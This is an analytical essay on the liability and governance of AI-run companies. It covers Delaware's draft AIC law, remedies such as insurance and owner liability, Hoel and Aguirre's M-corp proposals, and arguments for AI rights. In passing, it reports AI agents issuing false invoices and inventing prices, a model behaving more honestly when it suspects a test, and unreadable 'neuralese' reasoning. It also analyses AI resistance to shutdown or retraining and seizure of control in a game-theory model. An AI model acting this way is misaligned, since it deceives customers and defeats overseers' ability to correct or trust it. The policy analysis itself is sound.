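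Good reasons support the literal reading. The duty has no upper limit and survives even if Holdings dissolves. Letting creditors enforce the duty would also be of little use if it stopped applying when the company owed them more than it had.

The case that the owner has no duty to fund every judgment is at least as strong. The main shield protects the member from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and such a duty would remove almost all of that protection. The draft also includes a test of whether the company had enough capital at the time of the harmful act, which would hardly matter if the owner had to add capital afterwards anyway. Zeberkiewicz, the law's main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC's owners would be protected much like those of any limited liability company.

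A judge might adopt a compromise. If Wren had been $60,000 below the required capital on the day of the accident, Holdings would have to add that $60,000 but not pay the judgment. The text doesn't state this rule, but it would give both provisions some effect.

Holdings might also try to escape liability by dissolving Wren as soon as the victims sued. Once a company dissolves, the draft limits a member's total liability for outstanding claims to what the member received from the company after dissolution. It is unclear whether that limit would cancel a capital contribution that was already due.

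Under the reimbursement rule, an AIC must repay its member for sums the member has to pay in a lawsuit because it is the member, unless the member broke its duties of loyalty and care or took out money it should have left in. Failing to add capital is not one of these exceptions, so Holdings could lose a case over the missing $60,000, pay it to Wren, and then ask Wren for it back. A court would probably refuse to order the repayment, but the legislature could easily remove the doubt. It could also cap the amount an owner would have to add, so that investors and victims would know the limit.

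All this matters only if Holdings has money. A victim who wins $19.95 million from a company that owns nothing except Wren has gained very little, and a second layer of limited liability still protects Ines.

### What an agent is presumed to know and intend

Many legal claims depend on what the defendant knew or meant. Fraud, for instance, generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The draft supplies presumptions to avoid arguments about whether software can know anything.

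The agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent has, keeps, or "can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to have intended everything it did and any consequences that an ordinarily careful person could reasonably have foreseen.

*Quoine v B2C2* made it possible for a company to benefit from a mistake because no human noticed it. These rules would prevent that. Wren could not easily deny knowing that a $3 quotation for proofreading was a mistake.

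But the presumption about knowledge is very broad. A language model can derive a great deal of medicine and engineering from its training, and perhaps the contents of many patents. Wren would start each case presumed to know all of it, including facts its manager never considered during the job. Wren could probably try to prove otherwise, but the draft does not explain what evidence would be enough.

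The presumption about intent could hurt victims. An ordinary person could foresee that a wrong flow rate might injure a patient, so Delaware law would presume that Wren's manager intended the injury. Liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder intended. Unless the policy addressed presumed intent, the insurer could cite the presumption as a reason not to pay.

Neither presumption applies to Holdings, the owner. The presumptions make it easier for a victim to win against Wren, which may have no money, but do little to help the victim show what Holdings knew. Holdings has a right to see all of Wren's records, so a court could decide that it should have known what was in them. Otherwise, an owner could lower its risk of liability by never looking at the records.

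### Defining liability or shielding it?

Critics of Delaware's proposal for AI-run companies think it leaves too much unresolved about who is liable for harm. In WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea*, Christopher Bruner, a professor of business law at the University of Georgia, says there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for the harm that such companies could do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania calls the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about companies "outsourcing liability".

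Hoffman's worry would apply, for example, to a large translation firm that kept its manuals for kettles and moved its manuals for chemical plants into an AIC. The firm would still profit from the risky work, but an accident might cost it only what it had put into the AIC. Large firms can already do this with ordinary subsidiaries, but with an AIC, victims would lose two of the arguments they use against a parent company.

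Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, replied, "We're not trying to shield liability." She said the aim was to define exactly who is liable when something goes wrong. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the proposal, told a committee meeting in June that agents are already making transactions for which no one is clearly accountable. His example was Morgan Stanley, which he said lets AI agents use stock trading platforms.

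Her reply is fair for agents that nobody can trace, because a registered company with a capital reserve is much better than an anonymous program. It works badly for Callahan's example, because Morgan Stanley is easy to find and current law would normally hold it responsible for what its software does. Moving those trades into an AIC would make it less clear who pays. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Zeberkiewicz's view that the liability shield is the reason to take part. The draft does define who is liable, but for most accidents it makes only the AIC liable.

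Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, thinks Delaware would be irresponsible to ignore AI-run companies, given how many businesses form there. That is a good reason to write a law, but it doesn't settle how strongly the law should protect owners from liability. Delaware's Department of State declined to answer WHYY's questions, including whether it was paying Nay's company, Norm Ai.

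### Crime without a criminal

American courts usually convict a company for crimes its employees commit. If a salesman pays a bribe to win his employer a contract, the employer can be guilty too, because the law treats his act and intention as the company's. Wren's manager is not a person, so a prosecutor has no guilty employee to start from.

A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The person punished was the one sitting nearest the machine. In a business with no human managers, that might be a shop attendant.

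Diamantis has suggested inferring a company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, whether by people or algorithms. One false invoice could be a glitch, but Qwen's repeated invoices to strangers looked much more like fraud.

Logs could help a court tell the difference. Andon Labs' test for counting lies in its vending simulation could also work in court, and few fraud prosecutors get evidence as clear as the record of Claude Opus 5.5 inventing a supplier's prices.

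Most logs will be less helpful. An agent's written reasons may not be what caused its actions, and an owner who fears prosecution can choose an agent that writes down very little. Investigators could run the same agent through the same situation a hundred times, which they can't do with a human suspect. But if the agent behaves better when it suspects a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 seemed to in one small experiment, the reruns would make it look more honest than it was.

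Delaware's presumption of intent would make a prosecutor's job much easier, but it might not be allowed in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. Prosecutors have to prove intent, and if that holds for companies too, Delaware's presumption would mainly help people who sue for damages.

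A conviction might not achieve much either. A court cannot collect a $1 million fine from a company with $150,000, and if Wren pays a fine before its victims win their case, they have less left to collect. The court or the state could dissolve Wren, but dissolving it leaves the software running.

Ines could go to prison if she took part in the crime. For a few offences, mostly involving food and medicines, she would not need to have taken part. John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, was fined $250 over rats in one of its warehouses, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975. He had left the cleaning to others, but he had the authority to fix the problem.

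Legislators could apply the same rule to the owners of AI-run companies, so that somebody always has a personal reason to keep the agent within the law. But an owner might then become a criminal because of a decision she could not have predicted, which seems tolerable if the penalty is a $250 fine but much less so if it is a prison sentence.

### Comparing the remedies

The chemical plant example gives a rough way to compare the civil remedies. Wren gains $50,000 by skipping the check, so a remedy deters it only if skipping the check is expected to cost Wren and its owner more than that.

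| Remedy | Expected cost of skipping the check | Does it deter Wren? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | No |
| Strict liability | $1,500 | No |
| $1 million in net assets | $10,000 | No |
| Owner also liable, with $3 million of her own | $31,500 | No |
| Owner also liable, with $30 million of her own | $200,000 | Yes |
| $20 million of insurance, priced for this risk | At least $200,000 | Yes |
| $20 million of insurance at the same price for everyone | Close to nothing | No |

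**Strict liability** makes a defendant pay for harm even if it was careful. Its row shows no improvement because the $1,500 is already based on the victims winning. In practice, they might fail to prove carelessness half the time. Strict liability would then double Wren's expected loss from $750 to $1,500, which is still far too little. The rule is more useful against a defendant with money, such as a large developer. It would also spare courts from deciding how careful a reasonable AI agent should be.

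The drawback of strict liability is that careful companies pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and some may stop offering useful services. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, raised concerns about strict liability in a separate Delaware bill on chatbots and warned that the bill's vague terms would leave companies unsure how to comply. Its members would be among the defendants, but its complaint about vague terms is reasonable, because a company that cannot tell which activities carry strict liability cannot price the risk.

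Requiring companies to hold more capital is a good way to protect suppliers and customers with ordinary claims, but an expensive way to deal with rare disasters. Wren would need more than $5 million in capital to be deterred and $20 million to pay the victims in full. If money in reserve earns five percentage points less than it would elsewhere, holding $20 million costs $1 million a year, and only large firms could afford to start an AI-run company.

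**Owner liability** doesn't require anyone to set money aside, and it holds liable the person who chose the agent and can switch it off. But it works only if the owner is rich enough, as the two rows in the table show. It also gives a rich owner a reason to put somebody poorer, or an empty company like Holdings, in her place. To prevent this, a law would have to hold liable the people who ultimately profit, which would discourage some of them from investing in safe businesses.

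**Compulsory insurance** spreads the cost of a disaster over many companies, so each needs only enough money for its premium. Wren's premium for this one job would have to be at least $200,000 plus the insurer's own costs, so Wren would do the expert check instead.

That depends on the insurer knowing whether Wren does the check. If the insurer charges every translation company $5,000 a year, Wren can skip the check without risking even its own $150,000, so it would behave worse with insurance than without. The insurer would need to read the agent's logs and raise the price when it found skipped checks. The insurer also has very little experience to base its prices on, because the trial businesses of 2026 were few and short-lived.

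The draft falls far short of this. An AIC may buy insurance but does not have to, and the clause mentions only liability connected with being a member. The sandbox committee could require cover for victims as a condition of approval, but nothing obliges it to.

In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a California working group on advanced AI, Weil, Arnold and Bullock describe insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a replacement for it. An insurer that pays only what its customer owes will pay little if the law has already excused the customer. They also call safe harbours, which protect companies from ordinary liability, a risky bet while nobody knows how large the dangers are. This warning applies to the part of Delaware's shield that protects the owner, although the shield is not a complete safe harbour because the AIC itself stays liable.

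For businesses that can injure people, compulsory insurance looks like the best of these remedies, backed by some liability for the owner. Many business policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Such a policy would not help a patient injured two years after Wren closed, so Wren would have to pay for several years of further cover before it could dissolve.

The required amount of cover would also have to rise with prices and suit the type of work. American law still requires most interstate trucking companies to carry at least $750,000 of cover, a minimum set in the 1980s. If the insurer makes the expert check a condition of the policy and Wren breaks that condition, the insurer should still have to pay the victims, and then recover what it can from Wren and its owner.

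## Should every company have a person in control?

Insurance can compensate an injured patient, but it does not give the company a person who might have refused to send out the manual. Some researchers therefore want every company to have a person who really controls it and answers for what it does. Delaware's officials would rather let AI agents manage some companies under supervision and learn from the results. Both groups want courts to be able to hold somebody responsible, but they disagree over whether that person must also be in control.

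### The advantage of having nobody to imprison

Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argue that companies should have a person in control. They define a machine corporation, or M-corp, as a company run by AI with no person in real control. Their central point, as Markovic (2026) reports in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, is that an M-corp that breaks the law faces a fine or dissolution at worst, whereas a competitor's human managers also risk prison.

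Suppose two translation firms could each earn an extra $40,000 by falsely certifying that an expert had checked their manuals. Each would have a 10% chance of getting caught and paying a $200,000 fine. The owner of the first firm manages it herself. If caught, she would also face a one-in-five chance of prison, which she would pay $2 million to avoid. The second firm is an M-corp.

| | Human-run firm | M-corp |
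|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected fine | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost of prison | $40,000 | $0 |
| Overall result | −$20,000 | +$20,000 |

Only the M-corp would cheat. It could then use the money from cheating to charge less than the human-run firm, which might lose its customers. A fine of more than $400,000 would deter both firms, but it would deter the M-corp only if it had that much to lose, and a small company like Wren does not.

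The law has long relied on having people to punish. *Law at the Speed of AI* observes that when legislators have made non-human entities legal persons, responsibility has stayed tied to identifiable humans, who suffer if the entity breaks the law. Chesterman adds that limited liability already tempts owners to take risks at other people's expense, and that giving AI a similar shield would make this worse. He also sees no need for it, because software can already trade on behalf of people.

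The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns of an "AI state", a country whose people are in effect ruled by non-human corporations. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) responds that companies already act as non-human intelligences that pursue profit whatever the damage to human life, citing the Dutch East India Company and fossil fuel companies. This is a good reason not to expect too much from a human chief executive. But prosecutors can charge an ordinary company's executives, and its employees can refuse orders or go to the newspapers, none of which is possible with an M-corp.

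### Fleets of sister companies

Hoel and Aguirre's most alarming scenario involves thousands of M-corps registered in the Marshall Islands and doing business in the United States or the European Union. When regulators pursue one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold them. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person runs many fake identities on a computer network, though the M-corps are real companies with the right to sue.

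Suppose a regulator needs three months to close one company and can work on ten at a time. It can then close 40 a year. A group of 1,000 companies could maintain its size by forming just 40 new ones a year, which would cost $40,000 at $1,000 each. The regulator would do much better with a single order against the whole group, but first it would have to prove that the companies belonged together.

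The lawsuits would be harder to automate. American federal courts generally require a company to appear through a licensed lawyer, so a person would have to sign each challenge and could face discipline for filing baseless ones. Moving money held in a bank is also risky, because creditors can ask a court to reverse transfers that a debtor made to avoid paying them. The scenario is most plausible for a group that keeps its money in cryptocurrency and its companies in several countries.

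No such fleet exists, and the trial businesses of 2026 could not make a profit. This is only limited reassurance, because a company set up to hold and hide assets does not need customers.

Prosecutors would also struggle to prove what an M-corp intended, because they would have to find the evidence in its reasoning logs, which Hoel and Aguirre expect to run to millions or even billions of documents. A full-time investigator who spent one minute on each document would need about eight years to read a million. Some developers are training models to reason in formats that people find harder to read, which researchers call "neuralese".

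### What Hoel and Aguirre want

According to Markovic, they propose that governments should:

- make sure that at least one identifiable person really controls, and answers for, each company that forms or operates in their territory;
- set up a national registry that gives each AI agent an ID, like a number plate, and ties it to a human supervisor;
- ban AI reasoning that people cannot read;
- make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for harm;
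- update international money-laundering standards to cut M-corps off from banks.

Ines might already meet the first requirement, since she owns Wren and can switch off its manager. But she would become responsible for Wren's actions and so lose much of the protection of limited liability. The drafters would still have to decide whether she was responsible for every mistake or only for those she could have prevented.

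The ban on unreadable reasoning would help investigators search the logs, probably using other AI systems. It would not guarantee that the reasons agents wrote down were their real ones. It could also make agents slower or more expensive, if unreadable formats are more efficient.

The banking proposal may be the most powerful because it does not depend on the country that registered the company. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the money-laundering standards that most countries follow. It can publicly list countries that fall short, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. If the standards required banks to identify the person who controls a company as well as its owners, an M-corp would have trouble opening an account almost anywhere.

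### The case for a supervised trial

Supporters of Delaware's plan start from the claim that AI-run companies are coming anyway. John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 essay in *Science* arguing that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company alone. Lawrence Cunningham also expects such companies, which is why he thinks Delaware cannot responsibly ignore them.

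Delaware's case is strongest when AICs are compared with today's AI-run businesses, which may have no reserve and need not tell the state that software makes the decisions. An AIC would need a reserve and a log of its actions. A trial could show how often reserves run out, what sort of harm the agents do and whether owners can actually switch them off. Legislators could then write a permanent law from experience, whereas they would learn much less if they banned the companies first.

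Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also argue that law can make AI behave well, because making and interpreting laws turns human values into "legible directives". But such directives have little effect by themselves. In the experiment with two colluding firms, monitoring and fines achieved far more than a written ban. The trial would therefore depend more on how closely officials watched the companies than on the text of the law.

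*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* proposes a compromise. It argues that a ban on AI managers would forgo value they could create, but it would allow them only in private firms that are not corporations, so large public corporations would keep human managers. This would protect shareholders in listed companies, but not necessarily anyone else. Wren is a private LLC, and a fleet of M-corps would probably consist of private companies too.

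### The inquiry in Congress

On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot reports that Comer wanted details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and that he warned his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. In his news release, which Targeted News Service carried the next day, he complained of a "lack of transparency".

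Comer's main fear is that an AI manager could protect owners and investors from liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar criticism in the *Financial Times*. He thought the liability shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. Markovic wrote in December that the draft had cleared a legislative subcommittee. That may not have been a vote in the General Assembly, because the state's AI Commission has its own subcommittee working on the law.

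Congress could stop the trial by passing a law, because valid federal law overrides state law. A request for documents is far short of legislation, and a later chairman could drop the inquiry. The public may still learn some things from the inquiry that the draft would keep secret, such as what Norm Ai has contributed and whether anyone has tested the agents.

### Would rights make AI systems safer?

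Hoel and Aguirre want to keep AI systems from gaining the powers of a company. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people would be safer if AI systems had some of those powers in their own right, namely the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. Their argument concerns future systems of roughly human ability whose goals conflict with ours.

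Today an AI system is its developer's property. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib explains that developers have good reason to switch off or retrain a system that does what they want only 70% of the time, because one that did so 80% of the time would be worth more. Either would be terrible for the system's own goals, so a capable enough system has a reason to resist, and people who expect it to resist have a reason to act first.

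A simple game shows the problem. Each side can hold off or attack. For people, attacking means switching the AI off or retraining it. For the AI, it means seizing control. Suppose the results are worth this many points:

| | AI holds off | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People hold off | 3 each | People 0, AI 5 |
| People attack | People 5, AI 0 | 1 each |

Each side gains by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and get 1 point, although both would have been better off with peace.

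If the AI can own property and make enforceable contracts, the two sides can trade. Each gains 1 point a year from trading, and any attack ends the trade. Ten years of peace are then worth 13 points to each side, compared with 5 for a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that many small trades would make cooperation the better strategy for both. Small trades matter because neither side has to risk much at first.

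Trade does not remove the danger completely. In the game, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace depends on both sides believing it will last. The payoffs could also change if AI improves enough to do everything people do for it more cheaply. Trade would then be worth less to the AI, and seizing people's resources might be worth more. The argument also holds only if the AI cares about its income years from now, and nobody has shown that current agents do.

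Neither Delaware's trial nor Argentina's bill would test this idea. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes Delaware's plan as giving an AI agent "its own legal entity", but the company would belong to its member. Wren's manager could sign contracts but would own nothing itself.

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered American voters said AI should always be a tool that humans control, and 11% thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The institute campaigns against AI personhood, and the poll had no question about companies with an AI manager. Still, based on these results, a legislator who proposed Salib and Goldstein's plan would probably have little support.

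### Rights that a government can take back

A common objection to AI rights is that they would stop people from switching off a dangerous system. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Harari and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman have all raised it. Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that the objection confuses two kinds of legal person. Governments create companies and can dissolve them, but they can only recognise natural persons, such as human beings. A government that gave AI systems rights through companies could therefore withdraw those rights.

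Alexander and Simon think an off-switch could still be lawful even if some future AI systems became natural persons. An off-switch would suspend the system and save its model and current state so that someone could restart it, whereas a kill-switch would destroy it. American law lets officials quarantine people, commit them to hospital against their will or hold them before trial, if the procedure is fair. Suspending a dangerous AI could follow the same rules. Alexander and Simon do not recommend building such systems or giving rights to present ones, and no court has ruled on the question.

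Rights that the government can withdraw are safer for people but less valuable to the AI. In the game above, an AI that expected to lose its rights after two years would expect only 5 points from peace, the same as from attacking. Alexander and Simon accept that company status might be enough for ordinary trade, but they suspect that only rights the government cannot take away would reliably produce cooperation when the AI's survival is at stake.

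A legislature that can end an AI's rights whenever it likes keeps control but gives the AI less reason to trust it. A rule that allowed suspension only for stated reasons, with a prompt hearing, would reduce this conflict between control and trust. The rule would not help if copies of the AI were running where nobody could suspend them.

### Losing influence without a fight

Even a lasting peace could leave people with little say in how the world works. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems fill those roles more cheaply, the institutions lose a reason to serve people, even if no AI rebels or breaks the law.

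Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, then spends some of the savings on lobbying for rules that suit automated firms. The government comes to depend on those firms for tax revenue. People still vote, but they can no longer strike, and software may have replaced the officials who carry out their decisions.

The leading AI companies offer the clearest evidence for the first step. Pistillo and colleagues say these companies are handing work over to agents, including decisions about whether a model is safe and whether to release it. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that he wanted OpenAI to be the first big company run by an AI.

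The later steps are much more speculative. Delaware is a limited example of how a government might behave when it relies on companies for revenue. By Quinn's count, it has nearly 2.3 million registered businesses, more than two for every resident, and it depends heavily on their fees. TechSpot notes that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez has pointed to the fees that AICs could bring in. But Delaware's residents still elect its government, and a government that can tax automated firms can also distribute the revenue.

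Putting one person in charge of each company would not solve this problem. If 10,000 automated companies replaced a million workers, the rule would save 10,000 jobs. It would give courts somebody to punish, but most people would still lose the bargaining power that comes with being needed at work. They would need other sources of influence, such as part ownership of the companies.

### Is the control real?

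Hoel and Aguirre acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to be the accountable human. Nominee directors already pose the same problem. If a man lent his name to 40 companies, and the agent in each made 60 decisions a day, he could not spend even one minute on every decision, because that would take 40 hours a day.

Real control therefore can't mean approving everything. Arbel and colleagues would accept a registered owner, and want courts to develop rules on human responsibility "aggressively". Registration helps a victim find someone to sue, but the owner may know nothing about what the company is doing. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a stricter test in Australian law, where a company's officers include anyone who takes part in its decisions or can significantly affect its financial standing, whatever their title. This test would reveal that someone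 had only lent their name, but it would not provide a responsible person if the company had none.

Regulators could test whether the named person controls the company. An inspector could tell that person, without warning, to halt the company's payments within an hour, and suspend the company if they failed. Passing the test would show that the person could stop the company, though not that they had good judgement. Regulators could also limit how many companies one person may answer for, which would make it more expensive to hire someone who controls the company in name only.

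The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Delaware's draft already requires an AIC's owner to be able to terminate the agent. If it also required a named individual to hold that power and be liable for failing to use it, the draft would meet much of Hoel and Aguirre's first demand. They would still object to leaving the agent without routine supervision, which is the purpose of Delaware's trial.

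### Can one country bind another's companies?

Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how far a government can restrict companies formed elsewhere. They want their rule to cover every company that operates in a country, including a Marshall Islands company that sells translations in Ohio. By custom, though, the law of the place where a company formed determines who may manage it, and, as LoPucki has argued, governments compete for company fees.

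Governments can depart from that custom when they care enough. The European Union requires many foreign companies that handle Europeans' personal data to appoint a representative there. A large market can therefore set conditions for outsiders, although the representative can be a firm that serves hundreds of clients. A country could enforce a similar rule on AI-run companies through banks and large customers, but this would be harder with a company that sold digital services for cryptocurrency.

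Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez use the same difficulty to argue for the trial, because they expect AI-run companies to go offshore if they cannot form legally in the United States. But a founder who wants no supervision can go offshore whether or not Delaware runs its trial. Delaware could learn from the trial how to regulate founders who accept supervision, but the trial might do little about the companies that Hoel and Aguirre fear.

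### Could Delaware undo a trial?

Delaware's law would expire unless legislators extended it, and its committee could keep the number of companies small. In principle, that makes the trial easy to reverse. Supporters can reasonably say that allowing a few dozen supervised companies would be a small risk to take to learn what can go wrong.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez offer reassurance by noting that people objected to the modern corporation, the series LLC (an LLC divided into separate compartments) and the public benefit corporation, all of which later became widespread. Opponents can reply that this history also suggests a new type of company is hard to withdraw once people have started using it. Owners and their lawyers would have money at stake in an extension. Patibanda-Sanchez, who would chair the committee, has also been recruiting AI firms. When the governor signed the original resolution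 in 2025, she told them that "if you're building something game-changing, Delaware is where you want to be" (Delaware News, 2025).

Other governments may also act before the trial's results are known. A state that saw Delaware collecting fees could pass a permanent version without the committee or the reserve, and Delaware could not repeal that law. Argentina's bill has no trial period. If it passes, ending automated companies there will take another act of Congress, which their owners will have reason to oppose.
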